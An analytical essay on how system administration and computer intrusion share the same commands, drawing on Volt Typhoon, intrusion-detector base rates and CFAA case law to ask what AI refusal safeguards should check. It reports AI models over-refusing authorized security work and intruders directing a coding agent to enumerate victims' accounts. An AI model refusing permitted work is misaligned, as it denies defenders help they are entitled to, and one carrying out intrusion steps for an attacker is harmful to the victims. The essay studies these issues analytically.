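# Authorization or Technique: What Separates System Administration from Computer Intrusion, and What AI Safeguards Should Check

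## The same commands in administration and in intrusion

System administration is setting up an organization's computers and keeping them running. Computer intrusion is, roughly, breaking into them. The two share many commands because anyone who controls a computer, rightfully or not, can use the same built-in tools. This overlap has long troubled the people who watch networks for break-ins and the courts that try the cases. It now troubles AI companies too, because their models write and run such commands on request, and the companies have to decide which requests a model should refuse.

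In an example session, someone logs in to a company's file server from another computer with an administrator's username and password, lists the server's accounts, and creates a new one. They then schedule a task that copies the finance folder into an archive every night, and copy the task's script to a second server.

This is routine work when the company has hired a bookkeeper and the finance department has asked the administrator for an account and backups. The administrator lists the accounts to check whether the bookkeeper's user name is free. The nightly copy is the backup, and the administrator puts the script on the second server because older finance files there also need backing up. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Network and Computer Systems Administrators* includes adding users and assigning their security permissions among the typical duties of an occupation with about 331,500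 jobs in 2024.

A stranger who has obtained the administrator's password can run exactly the same commands as the Monday job. From the list, the stranger learns who uses the server. The new account provides a way back in after the administrator changes the password. The nightly copy gathers the company's latest financial documents in one place, and the script goes to the second server to do the same there.

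Each of the five steps falls under an entry in ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack behavior that the American nonprofit MITRE maintains. *Remote Services* (2017) covers logging in with a valid account and notes that legitimate administrative programs use the same services. *Create Account* (2017) advises defenders to watch for `net user` and `useradd`, the ordinary commands for adding a user on Windows and Linux. *Scheduled Task/Job* (2017) notes that all major operating systems include scheduling utilities, and *Lateral Tool Transfer* covers copying files by plain file sharing or with standard tools such as `scp`. *Account Discovery* (2017) covers listing accounts, and two of its examples are campaigns in which the intruders had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, look for accounts on their victims' systems.

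### Technique, authorization and scope

A *technique* is what someone does on a computer (the command, tool or method), regardless of who does it or with whose permission. *Authorization* is permission for a given person to do a given thing on a given system, from someone entitled to give it. The administrator and the stranger use the same techniques, but only the administrator has authorization.

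Authorization in this sense is different from the computer's check, which engineers often also call authorization. According to Microsoft's *schtasks commands*, the manual page for the Windows scheduling tool, anyone scheduling tasks on a remote computer must belong to its Administrators group or supply the credentials of someone who does. The stranger can supply those credentials, so both sessions pass the check. The server tests only the account and its rights, and has no means of testing whether the company agreed to the session.

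Permission also has a *scope*, which is the systems, actions and dates it covers. The finance department asked for backups of finance files on two servers. If the administrator ran the same script on the personnel files out of curiosity, that would fall outside the scope, even though the person, password and technique would be the same.

The stranger in the second telling brought no malware but intruded with tools already on the target, which security people call *living off the land*. The US National Security Agency (NSA) press release *Combatting Cyber Threat Actors Perpetrating Living Off the Land Intrusions* (2024) also contrasts existing tools with malicious code. Real campaigns work this way, including one by Chinese state-sponsored intruders that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2023) warned about.

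Copying the script to the second server is a small instance of *lateral movement*, which means going from one computer in a network to others. The new account and the nightly task give the stranger *persistence*, which is access that survives a restart, a logout or a password change. MITRE's *Persistence* describes it as an adversary's way of keeping a foothold. The bookkeeper's account would also survive a change of the administrator's password, but nobody would find that suspicious.

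A third person could type the same five commands after being hired by the company to test how much access a stolen password would give. This work is a *penetration test*, an attack on a system carried out with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. Its scope is usually set out in writing. A 2008 bulletin from NIST, the US standards institute, describes "rules of engagement", the detailed guidelines and constraints that the parties settle before a security test begins. Government agencies also run such exercises with living-off-the-land techniques. CISA's *Joint Guidance Identifying and Mitigating LOTL* draws partly on assessments in which several of the agencies behind it had their own teams play the attacker and maintain undetected access using a network's own tools.

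### How AI models come to refuse

A *refusal* is a model declining a request, or a separate filter blocking it. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers usually start with a detailed written policy, then train the model on human-written and generated examples that follow it, until the model declines the kinds of request the policy rules out. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) names two common training methods: reinforcement learning from human feedback, which pushes the model toward answers that human raters prefer, and Constitutional AI, in which a model judges answers against written principles and so replaces many of the raters. Training produces a learned tendency to refuse rather than a list of forbidden commands. A *classifier* is a separate automated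 filter that reads requests or outputs and flags or blocks some of them, even where the model itself would have answered. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, can be run without classifiers. For *Toward a safer future* (2026), Artificial Analysis' safety ranking of AI models, testers ran open-weight models this way on local machines, since a motivated misuser could do the same, but reached proprietary models through their makers' own services.

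Both layers work mainly from text. An administrator, a stranger and a tester might all use the same words to ask a model for the five-step session's script. Campbell and colleagues give the example of a user who asks how a certain persistence mechanism works. The user could be a defender trying to stop an attack or an attacker trying to carry one out. A *dual-use request* is one that could serve either defense or attack if fulfilled. Refusing it can deny help to people with every right to ask. In July 2026, InternetUA's Ukrainian news report *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* described models that refused to analyze an exploit, a working demonstration of a software flaw, even for researchers who had the product owner's permission.

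### The argument

From observations like these one can build an argument about what AI safeguards should check:

1. Administration and intrusion share their techniques.
2. Lack of authorization is what makes an act an intrusion.
3. A request to an AI model does not reveal whether the act is authorized.
4. So AI safeguards must rely on verified context, not on refusing techniques.

*Verified context* means facts about the user, the organization or the target system that someone has checked without relying on the user's claims in the prompt.

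The session shows that administrators and intruders share five everyday actions, and Linder and colleagues write that many of the techniques in ATT&CK have legitimate uses. But the argument from shared techniques requires that all, or nearly all, of the techniques an AI company might want its model to refuse have legitimate uses. MITRE's list for lateral movement includes some that would be unusual in routine upkeep, such as taking over a colleague's open remote session or logging in with a stolen password hash (the scrambled form in which a computer stores a password). A penetration tester might do either with the owner's permission. The overlap is therefore close to complete if "administration" includes authorized testing, and much smaller if it means only routine upkeep.

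Frequency also matters, because a technique that both administrators and intruders use is still evidence of intrusion if intruders use it far more often. Linder and colleagues compare two requests for help making software start automatically, one when a user logs in to Windows and the other when a Cisco Meraki network device boots. Both fall under the same ATT&CK technique. In the framework's ratings, which rest on expert judgment, the Windows request is quite common among legitimate users and the Cisco request is quite uncommon.

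The claim about authorization could be true by definition. The US government's workforce framework for cybersecurity, which CISA publishes, describes systems administration as setting up and maintaining systems "in adherence with organizational security policies and procedures", so work that broke those policies would not count as administration. Such a definition is legitimate, but it gives an AI company little guidance. The company wants to prevent damage, and the claim helps it only if damage and lack of permission occur together often enough.

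The stranger differs from the administrator in purpose as well as permission, so comparing the two accounts of the session cannot show which difference matters. Better test cases vary purpose and permission separately. An administrator with every right to log in might copy the finance folder to sell it, while an outsider might get in uninvited, touch nothing and warn the company. The administrator does more harm, even though the outsider is more clearly an intruder. Using authorization to separate administration from intrusion also requires a definite answer to the question "was this authorized?", and the US Supreme Court's divided decision in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) suggests that a court sometimes has to decide.

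The text of a request does not settle whether the user has permission. Linder and colleagues say much the same of intent, which they think nobody can reliably deduce from a request in general. But the text can still provide evidence. If someone asks how to run the five-step session on an ex-partner's laptop, there is good reason to doubt that they have permission.

*How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, a guide from the company Scale AI (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026), says that the people who ask AI models for security help are overwhelmingly developers, students and defenders, though it gives no figure. Suppose that one requester in a thousand is an intruder. By Bayes' rule, the odds after reading a request equal the odds beforehand multiplied by how many times likelier an intruder is than a legitimate user to send it. If the text of a request never helped tell the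 two apart, that factor would always be 1, and the odds would stay at 1 to 999. If an intruder is twenty times likelier to send the request, the odds rise to 20 to 999, or about 2 percent. The request is then some evidence of intrusion, but refusing such requests would still turn away about fifty legitimate users for every intruder. Whether refusal is justified depends on how much damage the one intruder could do with the answer, which is partly a question about technique.

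Stating permission in a prompt does not show that the user is authorized, since anyone can type the sentence. Even when a request opens with "I am a penetration tester", Oathout and colleagues score it on what it asks for. Campbell and colleagues write that authorization in real security operations is "explicit, auditable, and role-based". A sentence in a prompt is explicit, but the model has no record to audit and cannot confirm the role.

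Even if all three premises are true, they are not enough to establish the conclusion. They concern what a request fails to show, and leave open whether anyone can check the missing facts. In the five-step session, those facts are that the person works for the company, that the finance department asked for the work, and that both servers fall within that request. An identity check addresses only who the person is, and it might get even that wrong if the stranger has also got into the administrator's account with the AI company.

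The premises still allow some safeguards that look at technique. Linder and colleagues propose that developers set aside the stated purpose of a request and weigh its content: how much of an attack the answer would complete, how much harm that attack could do, how much expertise it takes, how much the answer would help defenders, and how often legitimate users ask for such a thing. Artificial Analysis limits its ranking to harms it considers to have "no legitimate use", and offensive cyber is one of the areas it covers. If some requests do have no legitimate use, a company can refuse them without knowing who sent them.

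This is why the "must" in the conclusion is a much stronger claim than "may usefully". Verified context is useful if checked facts let a company help defenders it would otherwise refuse, without helping attackers much more. Campbell and colleagues want models to be able to take authorization into account, which requires only that verified context be useful in this sense, and Linder and colleagues themselves suggest wider access for users who have proved their identity. Justifying the "must" would require showing that safeguards without verified context fail in all cases, and that refusals based on technique should not be used alongside it. The companies that have begun to vet users have not gone that far. InternetUA reported that Anthropic's and OpenAI's access programs reduce refusals for verified specialists but keep the basic bans on plainly harmful actions.

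## How much technique reveals about intrusion

Intruders who rely mostly on an administrator's tools can go unnoticed for years. In 2023, CISA and its partners warned about Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group. CISA published a fuller account in February 2024, *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*, with the NSA, the FBI and agencies from four allied countries. The US agencies had confirmed intrusions at multiple organizations, mainly in communications, energy, transport and water. They saw signs that the group had kept access to some victims' networks for at least five years. They believe it was positioning itself to disrupt these services in a crisis or conflict with the United States.

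### Volt Typhoon's tools

The advisory lists twenty tools and commands, most of them mundane, that the group used to look around its victims' networks. `whoami` prints the name of the account in use, `ping` tests whether another computer answers, `tasklist` shows the running programs, and `xcopy` copies files. The list also includes `net`, which can add a user, as in the five-step session, and PowerShell, the scripting language Windows administrators use to automate much of their work.

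A typical intrusion began with a flaw in an internet-facing device, such as a firewall. The intruders then obtained an administrator's credentials and used Remote Desktop, a standard Windows service for controlling another computer, to log in to the domain controller, the server that keeps the accounts for a whole Windows network. They copied the account database with Windows' own utilities and took the copy away to crack its passwords. After that they did little except look around and sometimes return for a fresh copy. CISA and its partners think the intruders took the database from three domain controllers at one victim over four years.

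Even this well-known case of living off the land includes steps that an administrator would seldom have reason to take. The group broke in through the firewall, which an administrator with a working password does not need to do. It also deleted selected log entries and, in at least one case, ran Mimikatz, a program for extracting passwords from Windows computers.

The joint guidance that CISA and its partners published the same month gives several reasons why defenders struggle to tell such intruders from staff. Security software vendors may assume that built-in tools are safe. Default logging settings leave out much of the detail that would distinguish an intruder from the IT department. Vulnerability scanners and other automated systems constantly do things that look suspicious, which overwhelms analysts with alerts. Security staff often work apart from the administrators, so they don't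 know what normal administration looks like in their own company. Defenders also rarely detect CISA's red teams, which play the attacker in its tests.

Only part of this evidence supports the premise that administration and intrusion share techniques. If a command was never logged, the defenders' failure to notice it is not evidence that it resembled an administrator's. In many of the red-team tests, the organization had no baseline, or record of normal activity, to compare against. The five years are therefore partly due to poor record-keeping. But CISA and its partners add that organizations with more mature defenses also find it hard to distinguish intrusion from administration, because the intruder's activity blends in with normal use of the system.

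The group is still active. The security firm Dragos found that it kept attacking US utilities through 2025, and Dragos's chief executive, Rob Lee, spoke of compromised sites that "we will never find", according to The Record's *Researchers warn Volt Typhoon still embedded in US utilities*. China denies any involvement. In October, Kapko (2026) reported in *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon’s covert, ephemeral network* that Black Lotus Labs, a research team at the telecom company Lumen, had notified hundreds of victims. Since late 2023, Volt Typhoon has worked through short-lived chains of hijacked routers and other devices, and it can build a new chain in less than two minutes.

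A list of known bad addresses is little use against a chain of compromised devices that lasts less than a day. In April 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and its partners warned against relying solely on static defenses. NCSC's *Defending Against China-Nexus Covert Networks of Compromised Devices* (2026) advises every organization to learn what normal traffic looks like on its edge devices, which connect its network to the internet.

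### What the text of a command gives away

In *SENTINEL*, Shoeb, Hasan and colleagues (2026) tried to separate malicious Windows commands from ordinary ones. They collected 6,613 ordinary commands, more than half from the logs of 50 company workstations. Their 436 malicious commands came from known campaigns, red-team exercises and abuse of built-in Windows programs.

The detector has four parts. A language model analyzes the meaning of each command, and a second network processes it character by character to recognize disguised spellings. A third part analyzes up to five commands from the same hour together, and a fourth measures how far a command departs from ordinary ones. When set to flag one ordinary command in a thousand, the detector caught 81.8 percent of the malicious ones.

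A second test measured the effect of overlap more directly. The researchers took fifty commands from government and Microsoft reports on Volt Typhoon, which they had kept out of the training data, and fifty ordinary commands that used the same tools. The detector caught 47 of the Volt Typhoon commands but also flagged five of the ordinary ones, a false-alarm rate of 10 percent. On the general validation data, it made about six errors in 1,058 commands, so its false-alarm rate there was at most about 0.6 percent. The detector was much more likely to flag ordinary commands when they used the same tools as the intruders.

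The text still carried some information, since the detector flagged malicious commands about nine times as often as ordinary ones. That ratio is rough because the test had only a hundred commands, many of them follow common templates, and Shoeb and colleagues say about a quarter of the malicious ones resemble something in the training data.

On its own, BERT, a widely used language model, correctly classified 99.29 percent of the general validation data but caught only 58 percent of the Volt Typhoon commands. The accuracy of 99.29 percent is less impressive than it looks, because a program that called every command ordinary would have been right about 94 percent of the time, the approximate share of ordinary commands in the collection, without catching any of the others.

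### Why most alarms are false

On a working network, malicious events make up far less than 6 percent of the total. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, used Bayes' rule to work out what this does to an alarm. If I stands for an intrusion and A for an alarm, the probability that an alarm is real is

P(I | A) = P(I) × P(A | I) / [P(I) × P(A | I) + P(not I) × P(A | not I)]

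where P(I) is the share of events that are malicious (the base rate), P(A | I) is the detection rate and P(A | not I) is the false-alarm rate.

Suppose that a company's computers log 1,000,000 events a day, 10 of them malicious, and that a detector catches 99 percent of malicious events and flags only 0.1 percent of the rest. It will raise about 10 true alarms a day. It will also raise about 1,000 false ones, since 0.1 percent of 999,990 is about 1,000. The formula gives

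0.00001 × 0.99 / (0.00001 × 0.99 + 0.99999 × 0.001) ≈ 0.0098

so under 1 percent of the alarms are real.

Catching all 10 malicious events instead of 99 percent of them would barely change the share of alarms that are real. But cutting the false-alarm rate to one in 100,000 would leave about 10 false alarms a day, so roughly half of all alarms would be real. Axelsson reached the same target for a hypothetical office with a million log records and two intrusions a day, and doubted that a detector could meet it while still catching most intrusions. At one false alarm per thousand records, only about 2 percent of that office's alarms would be real, and Axelsson expected its security officer to start ignoring the alarms.

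In the same example, the detector's alarm raises the chance that an event is malicious from one in 100,000 to about one in 100. That is a thousandfold increase, but the event is still very probably innocent.

Larroche (2026), of the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, re-tested three published detectors that look for unusual connections between computers in *On Fair and Realistic Performance Evaluations for Graph-Based Lateral Movement Detectors*. One dataset came from a real network of about 16,000 computers at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Of its about 370 million login events, 702 were malicious, or roughly one in 526,000.

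The best detector, Argus, gave a randomly chosen malicious login a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen ordinary one about 98 percent of the time. Yet its average precision, the share of alarms that are real averaged over looser and stricter settings, was 0.09 percent. That is several hundred times better than guessing, but it means that on average fewer than one alarm in a thousand was real. Argus's developers had reported 32 percent, but they had excluded every login that did not use the same protocol as the attackers, which removed many chances for a false alarm.

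These figures count individual events, and a defender does not have to catch every one. Almost all 702 malicious logins came from one computer in one simulated intrusion, and Larroche points out that an analyst who had found some of them could uncover the rest. A company can therefore set its detector to flag far fewer events. Suppose the detector in the worked example catches 20 percent of malicious events and flags one ordinary event in 100,000. It will raise about 2 true alarms and 10 false ones a day. If the 10 malicious events belong to one intrusion and the detector's chances of catching each are independent, it will miss all of them about 11 percent of the time. In practice the chances are not independent, because an intruder who evades the detector once will probably use the same method again.

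Google runs a system that accepts this tradeoff. *Democratizing ML for Enterprise Security* (Momeni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes deliberately broad text rules that pick out anything possibly suspicious, a small trained classifier that filters the results, and human analysts who review what remains. For living off the land, the rules reduce about 6 billion events a day to about 2,000, and the classifier passes 0.15 cases a day to the analysts, or roughly one a week. The number is this low partly because the engineers set the classifier's threshold to yield a chosen number of cases. The paper gives no long-run figure for how many of these cases were real.

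A reverse shell is a connection that a computer opens to an outside machine, giving someone there control of it. Over a year's worth of distinct commands, a version of the reverse-shell detector that learned from the analysts' verdicts raised 53 true alarms and 30 false ones, so about 64 percent were real. A version without this feedback raised 43 true and 107 false, or about 29 percent. Neither count includes attacks that both versions missed. Employees open reverse shells less routinely than they list accounts, which probably made the attacks easier to distinguish from normal work. Most of the improvement from feedback came from learning which odd-looking commands were normal at Google.

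All these detectors look for behavior that resembles an intruder's, whether or not it was authorized. Red teams produced the malicious events in both datasets that Larroche used, and 134 of the 436 malicious commands that Shoeb and colleagues collected. Red teams normally have the network owner's permission, so their work is a form of penetration testing. Labeling it as malicious makes sense for training a detector, because red teams imitate intruders. But a detector that flagged all 702 malicious logins at Los Alamos and nothing else would get a perfect score, even though every login it flagged was presumably authorized. The studies can therefore show how well technique separates intrusion from routine upkeep, but not how well it separates an intruder from a tester.

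### Order, timing and habit

A single command doesn't show who usually runs it, when, or from which computer. In a 1980 report that Axelsson quotes, James P. Anderson reasoned that someone using another person's account should be detectable because the intruder's activity adds to the owner's. The signs he listed were use outside normal hours and abnormal frequency of use, volume of data, and patterns in the choice of programs and files.

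The joint guidance from CISA and its partners recommends a similar but more automated approach. A company should record which tools its administrators use, which commands they run, at what hours, on which devices and in what order, and should use software to compare new activity with that record. Some departures are easy to spot. For example, the agencies write that a typical business user never opens a command prompt. In the five-step session, the stranger might log in from a computer that the administrator has never used, or while the administrator is logged in from another city.

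The order of commands matters because commands that are harmless individually can add up to an attack. Shoeb and colleagues give the example of someone who checks the current account, lists the users, reads system settings and then opens the tool that manages the account database. Volt Typhoon similarly moved from exploring systems to stealing passwords. But when they removed the part of their detector that compares commands, its accuracy on the Volt Typhoon test fell by only 2 percentage points. The detector was trained on just 355 malicious sequences and could analyze at most an hour of activity at a time, while the stages of a Volt Typhoon intrusion could be days or weeks apart.

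Departures from a user's usual habits can add to the evidence from a command. In the worked example, the odds that an alarm was real were about 1 to 100. Suppose the session also came from an unfamiliar computer, which is a hundred times as common in intrusions as in ordinary work. If the two signs are independent, the odds rise to about even, but often they won't be independent. An administrator called at three in the morning to repair a failed server may use an unfamiliar computer to run rare commands on a machine that somebody else normally looks after.

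A careful intruder can also imitate habits. Volt Typhoon studied its victims' staff and their typical behavior before breaking in, and CISA and its partners suspect that it sometimes avoided using stolen credentials outside working hours so as not to set off alarms. The acts that the intruder came to perform are harder to disguise. Larroche found such a difference in the second dataset, from a simulated company network. The three detectors did little or no better than chance at spotting lateral movement. When the test also counted other malicious activity, such as scanning the network for targets, which makes more noise, they ranked a malicious event above an ordinary one 80 to 86 percent of the time.

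Techniques differ greatly in how much they reveal about intrusion. Listing accounts reveals almost nothing. Copying the account database is more suspicious, though Shoeb and colleagues note that administrators do it to prepare for disaster recovery. Sending that copy to an outside computer to crack the passwords has few innocent explanations apart from a penetration test.

Encrypting a victim's files for ransom has almost no legitimate use. Administrators routinely encrypt files, but they make sure the owner can still read them. Locking a company out of its own files and demanding payment shows that the company did not give permission, so an AI company can ban help with it for all users.

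Owners can also change how much a technique reveals by deciding which tools to permit. CISA and its partners advise companies to pick a small set of administrative tools, log their use closely, and block or raise an alarm on everything else. For example, the use of PsExec, a Microsoft tool for running programs on other computers, is a strong sign of an intruder at a company whose administrators have agreed never to use it, but may be routine at another company. CISA's red teams often find that companies have exempted PsExec too broadly from their security rules because administrators use it regularly.

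The first premise is therefore right about a large share of what intruders do, including most of what Volt Typhoon did once inside, but not all of it. Technique is evidence about authorization, sometimes strong evidence, but it is not a substitute for checking authorization. For example, an analyst alerted to a new account on the finance server still has to ask the finance department whether it has hired a bookkeeper.

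## Authorization in the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

In a computer intrusion case, a US court has to decide both what permission the user had and which limits on that permission matter in law. It usually does so under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against computer intrusion. Congress passed a narrow computer-crime statute in 1984 and expanded it into the CFAA two years later. In *Van Buren v. United States*, Barrett (2021) explained for the Supreme Court that theft and trespass laws had fitted these cases badly, because an intruder can do a great deal without depriving the owner of any property in the traditional sense.

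### The words of the statute

The U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure § 1030* lists seven groups of offenses. The broadest, (a)(2), covers anyone who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization or exceeds authorized access, and thereby obtains" certain kinds of information, including "information from any protected computer". Barrett reads "protected computer" to include at least every computer that connects to the internet. The paragraph mentions no tool or method, so listing a server's accounts could be an offense if the person had no right to be on the server.

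Congress did not define "without authorization", but section 1030(e)(6) defines "exceeds authorized access" as "to access a computer with authorization and to use such access" to get or change information that the person "is not entitled so to obtain or alter".

Another offense, (a)(5)(A), applies to anyone who "knowingly causes the transmission of a program, information, code, or command" and by doing so "intentionally causes damage without authorization, to a protected computer". This covers any command that causes such damage without permission from someone entitled to give it. Damage means "any impairment to the integrity or availability" of data, programs, systems or information. Read literally, that includes deleting an old file, which administrators do all the time. The authorization must cover the damage itself, so someone who had permission to log in can still lack it.

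Six of the seven groups depend in some way on a lack of authorization. Only extortion, under (a)(7), does not always require it. Demanding money with a threat to damage a computer is a crime even if the person making the threat is allowed to use the computer.

On its face, the CFAA supports the second premise of the argument, that lack of authorization is what makes an act an intrusion. How strongly it does so depends on what "authorization" means, and federal courts disagreed about that for years.

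### Van Buren's license-plate search

Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, asked a man named Andrew Albo for a personal loan. Albo secretly recorded the request and took the recording to the local sheriff's office. It reached the FBI, which arranged a test. Albo offered Van Buren around $5,000 to look up a license plate in the state's law-enforcement database. Albo said the plate belonged to a woman he had met at a strip club and that he wanted to make sure she was not an undercover officer.

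Van Buren ran the search from his patrol car with his valid credentials, found the entry the FBI had created, and told Albo he had information to share. He knew from his training that the department forbade any personal use of the database. A jury convicted him of exceeding authorized access, and the trial court sentenced him to 18 months in prison.

Both sides agreed that Van Buren had permission to use the database and retrieve license-plate records from it. They disagreed about the word "so" in "entitled so to obtain". The government took it to mean "in the particular manner or circumstances" in which he had obtained the record, and argued that he was not entitled to obtain it through a corrupt search. Van Buren read "so" as referring to the one manner the definition had already mentioned, which was using a computer that one has permission to access.

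Barrett illustrates the difference with an employee who may open Folder Y but not Folder X. On Van Buren's reading, the employee breaks the law by taking a file from Folder X but not from Folder Y, whatever the purpose. On the government's reading, the employee could lawfully take a file from Folder Y to prepare for a meeting, but would commit a federal crime by taking the same file to help with a job application to a competitor.

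The Court adopted Van Buren's reading. The government had objected that it made the word "so" superfluous. Barrett replied that without "so", someone who pulled restricted personnel files off a computer could argue that the human resources department would have given him paper copies. The law's history also supported Van Buren's reading, because the 1984 statute had expressly covered people who used their access for purposes outside their permission, and Congress later removed those words.

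Barrett also worried that, because employers commonly say that work computers are for business only, the government's reading would make a criminal of an employee who read the news on one. Liability would even depend on how an employer worded its policy. The same corrupt search would be a federal crime if a police department forbade using its database for private purposes, but not if it forbade using *information from* the database for private purposes.

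Under the Court's reading, both halves of (a)(2) require what Barrett called a "gates-up-or-down inquiry". A person either can or cannot enter a computer, and either can or cannot enter a particular area of it. The vote was 6–3. Mann's *Justices narrow federal computer-fraud statute* lists three conservative justices and the Court's three liberals in the majority. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote a dissent, which Chief Justice John Roberts and Justice Samuel Alito joined.

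Justice Thomas focused on the word "entitled" rather than "so". On his reading, a person is entitled to do something only when the proper grounds for it exist. A valet may take a customer's car to park it, but not for a joyride. A car rental employee may look up a car's location if it has been stolen, but not to stalk a former girlfriend. Property law has long treated people who go beyond the owner's consent as wrongdoers, and he saw no reason to treat computers differently.

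The dissent's reading is closer to how people ordinarily talk about permission. Justice Barrett partly conceded this, writing that the dissent "might have a point" if Congress had not supplied its own definition. She answered that the dissent's examples all leave out the word "so". Justice Thomas would have let a permission's purpose limit its scope, while the majority considered only which areas of the computer it covers.

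The majority's result makes it hard to use authorization to separate acceptable conduct from wrongdoing. A police officer agreed to sell a search of a confidential database to a man who said he was worried about undercover police, yet the officer did not exceed his authorized access under (a)(2). Nor does an administrator who copies the finance folder to sell it or reads the personnel files out of curiosity, provided that the administrator's account can open them. However, an outsider who guesses a password, reads one dull file and warns the company about the weak password does violate (a)(2).

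Other laws can punish the corrupt officer and the thieving administrator, but a safeguard that copied the CFAA's idea of authorized access would not stop either of them.

### What can close a gate

A limit on access might be a password, a folder's permission settings, a line in the staff handbook or a letter from a lawyer. Footnote 8 of Justice Barrett's opinion in Van Buren v. United States leaves open whether the inquiry into authorization "turns only on technological (or 'code-based') limitations on access" or also depends on contracts and policies.

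The security writer Bruce Schneier (2021), in *The Supreme Court Narrowed the CFAA*, found footnote 8 of the *Van Buren* ruling confusing, because the ruling seemed to have already decided whether a written policy can limit authorization. The police department had such a policy, and breaking it did not make Van Buren guilty. The law professor Paul Ohm, in *The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act After Van Buren*, an essay for the American Constitution Society, offers a way to reconcile the two. The department's policy failed because it restricted the purposes of access, and the Court's reasoning did not depend on the restriction being in a policy. A written rule that said "never open this folder" would restrict which files a person may open, and footnote 8 leaves open whether breaking such a rule would violate the Act.

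If courts decide that authorization depends only on technical gates, unauthorized access will mean getting past a barrier, and courts will have to look at how the person got in. Exploiting a flaw in a login page would count, but opening a page that loads for every visitor would not. Authorization would then depend partly on technique, even though the text of (a)(2) doesn't mention it.

Even under the code-based reading, technique alone does not always show whether access was authorized. The stranger's login in the five-step session is a bypass only because the password belongs to someone else. Orin Kerr, the law professor who introduced this reading in 2003, counted both exploiting a weakness in a program and posing as another user as ways of getting around code. An observer might recognize the first from the commands themselves, but recognizing the second requires knowing who is typing them.

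Kerr later moved to a test based on social norms. In *Norms of Computer Trespass* (2016), he argued that the web is open by default, like a shop during business hours, and that an authentication requirement closes part of it. Such a requirement makes users prove who they are, for example by entering a password. He regarded a block on one internet address, which a visitor can avoid by connecting from another, as only a speed bump.

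The *Van Buren* opinion lends this test some support in another footnote, which cites the CFAA's ban on trafficking in passwords as a sign that Congress had authentication in mind. But the Court did not adopt the technical limit Kerr had urged, as the ABA Journal's *Supreme Court takes a byte out of computer crime law* reported.

Ohm opposes a rule that counts only code as a limit on access. A password and a well-founded cease-and-desist letter are both unambiguous notices to keep out, and the phrase "exceeds authorized access" does not favor ten hours of programming over ten hours of legal work. Ohm traces the preference for code to a libertarian habit of treating software as a force of nature rather than a set of choices that companies make. A code-only rule would also protect businesses that Ohm wants the law to reach, such as Clearview AI, which copied millions of photographs from social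 media sites to build a facial recognition system.

The strongest argument for Kerr's position is that people need notice of what is forbidden, because they can go to prison under the CFAA. A password prompt stops everyone who reaches it, while few people read the terms of service. Ohm accepts most of this. He would require an owner to revoke permission clearly and conspicuously, would disregard a letter that has no independent legal basis, and expects that terms of service will rarely if ever be enough. He also accepts that some passwords should not count, such as those for free accounts that a website gives to anyone who asks. Their main remaining disagreement is about a person who has received a clear personal warning and goes ahead without meeting any technical barrier.

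In *hiQ v. LinkedIn*, hiQ Labs copied public LinkedIn profiles and sold analyses of the data. LinkedIn tried to block the copying by technical means and sent a cease-and-desist letter, and hiQ asked a court to declare that it was not violating the CFAA. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, sided with hiQ in 2019 and again in 2022, after the Supreme Court told it to reconsider in light of *Van Buren*.

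In the second ruling, the judges reasoned that a page open to the whole public has no gate to raise or lower, so LinkedIn's letter could not make access to it unauthorized. Both rulings were preliminary, and neither was a final judgment on the CFAA. Later in 2022 the trial court found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, so a company can defeat a computer intrusion claim and still be liable for breach of contract.

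The same appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, had given a cease-and-desist letter more force in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), which involved accounts behind a login. A trial judge relied on that case in March 2026 to keep Perplexity's AI agent off Amazon, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the Ninth Circuit vacated the order in August because the user was the one who "accessed" Amazon.

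In workplace cases, courts increasingly define authorization by technical barriers rather than company policy. In January 2021 Nicole Durenleau, a compliance manager at a debt-collection firm, was at home with COVID when a state licensing deadline arrived. She gave her login to a colleague, Jamie Badaczewski, who used it at the office to open a spreadsheet of Durenleau's passwords and gave Durenleau the one she needed. The next day Badaczewski logged in as Durenleau again and emailed her the whole spreadsheet. Company policy forbade sharing passwords for any reason, and the firm sued both women under the CFAA.

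The Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania and some neighboring states, ruled for the women in 2025. NRA Group's *Application for Recall and Stay of the Mandate* (2025), the employer's appeal to the Supreme Court, reproduces the opinion, in which the court compares the firm's policies to road signs beside a raised gate. The law firm Ogletree Deakins quotes the holding that, without "evidence of code-based hacking", an employer cannot base a CFAA claim on a current employee's breach of computer-use policies. Badaczewski typed another person's password at Durenleau's request. Although this looks like posing as another user, the judges treated it as a breach of an office rule.

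The employer argued that footnote 8 had left this question open and that the Third Circuit had decided it too soon. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on March 30, 2026, as Mealey's *High Court Denies Debt Firm's Petition In CFAA Suit Against Ex-Workers* (2026) reported. Declining a case does not endorse the ruling below, so the question in footnote 8 is still open in the rest of the country. Even in the Third Circuit, the holding concerns current employees and workplace policies, not warnings to outsiders.

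The choice between code and contract matters most for administrators. An ordinary employee's account opens only some folders, so the technical gates roughly match what that employee is permitted to access. An administrator's account often opens everything. If only technical gates count, administrators can hardly ever violate (a)(2) on the servers they run, whatever their employers have told them. If an outright written ban also counts, a company could put the personnel files off limits to them with a memo.

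### Limits that nobody wrote down

Permission to use a computer can have limits that neither code nor contract sets. In November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer across the early internet. It spread much faster than he had expected and brought down machines at universities, military sites and research centers. Its methods of entry included guessing passwords and exploiting flaws in two ordinary services, one that delivered email and one, called finger, that gave out information about a computer's users.

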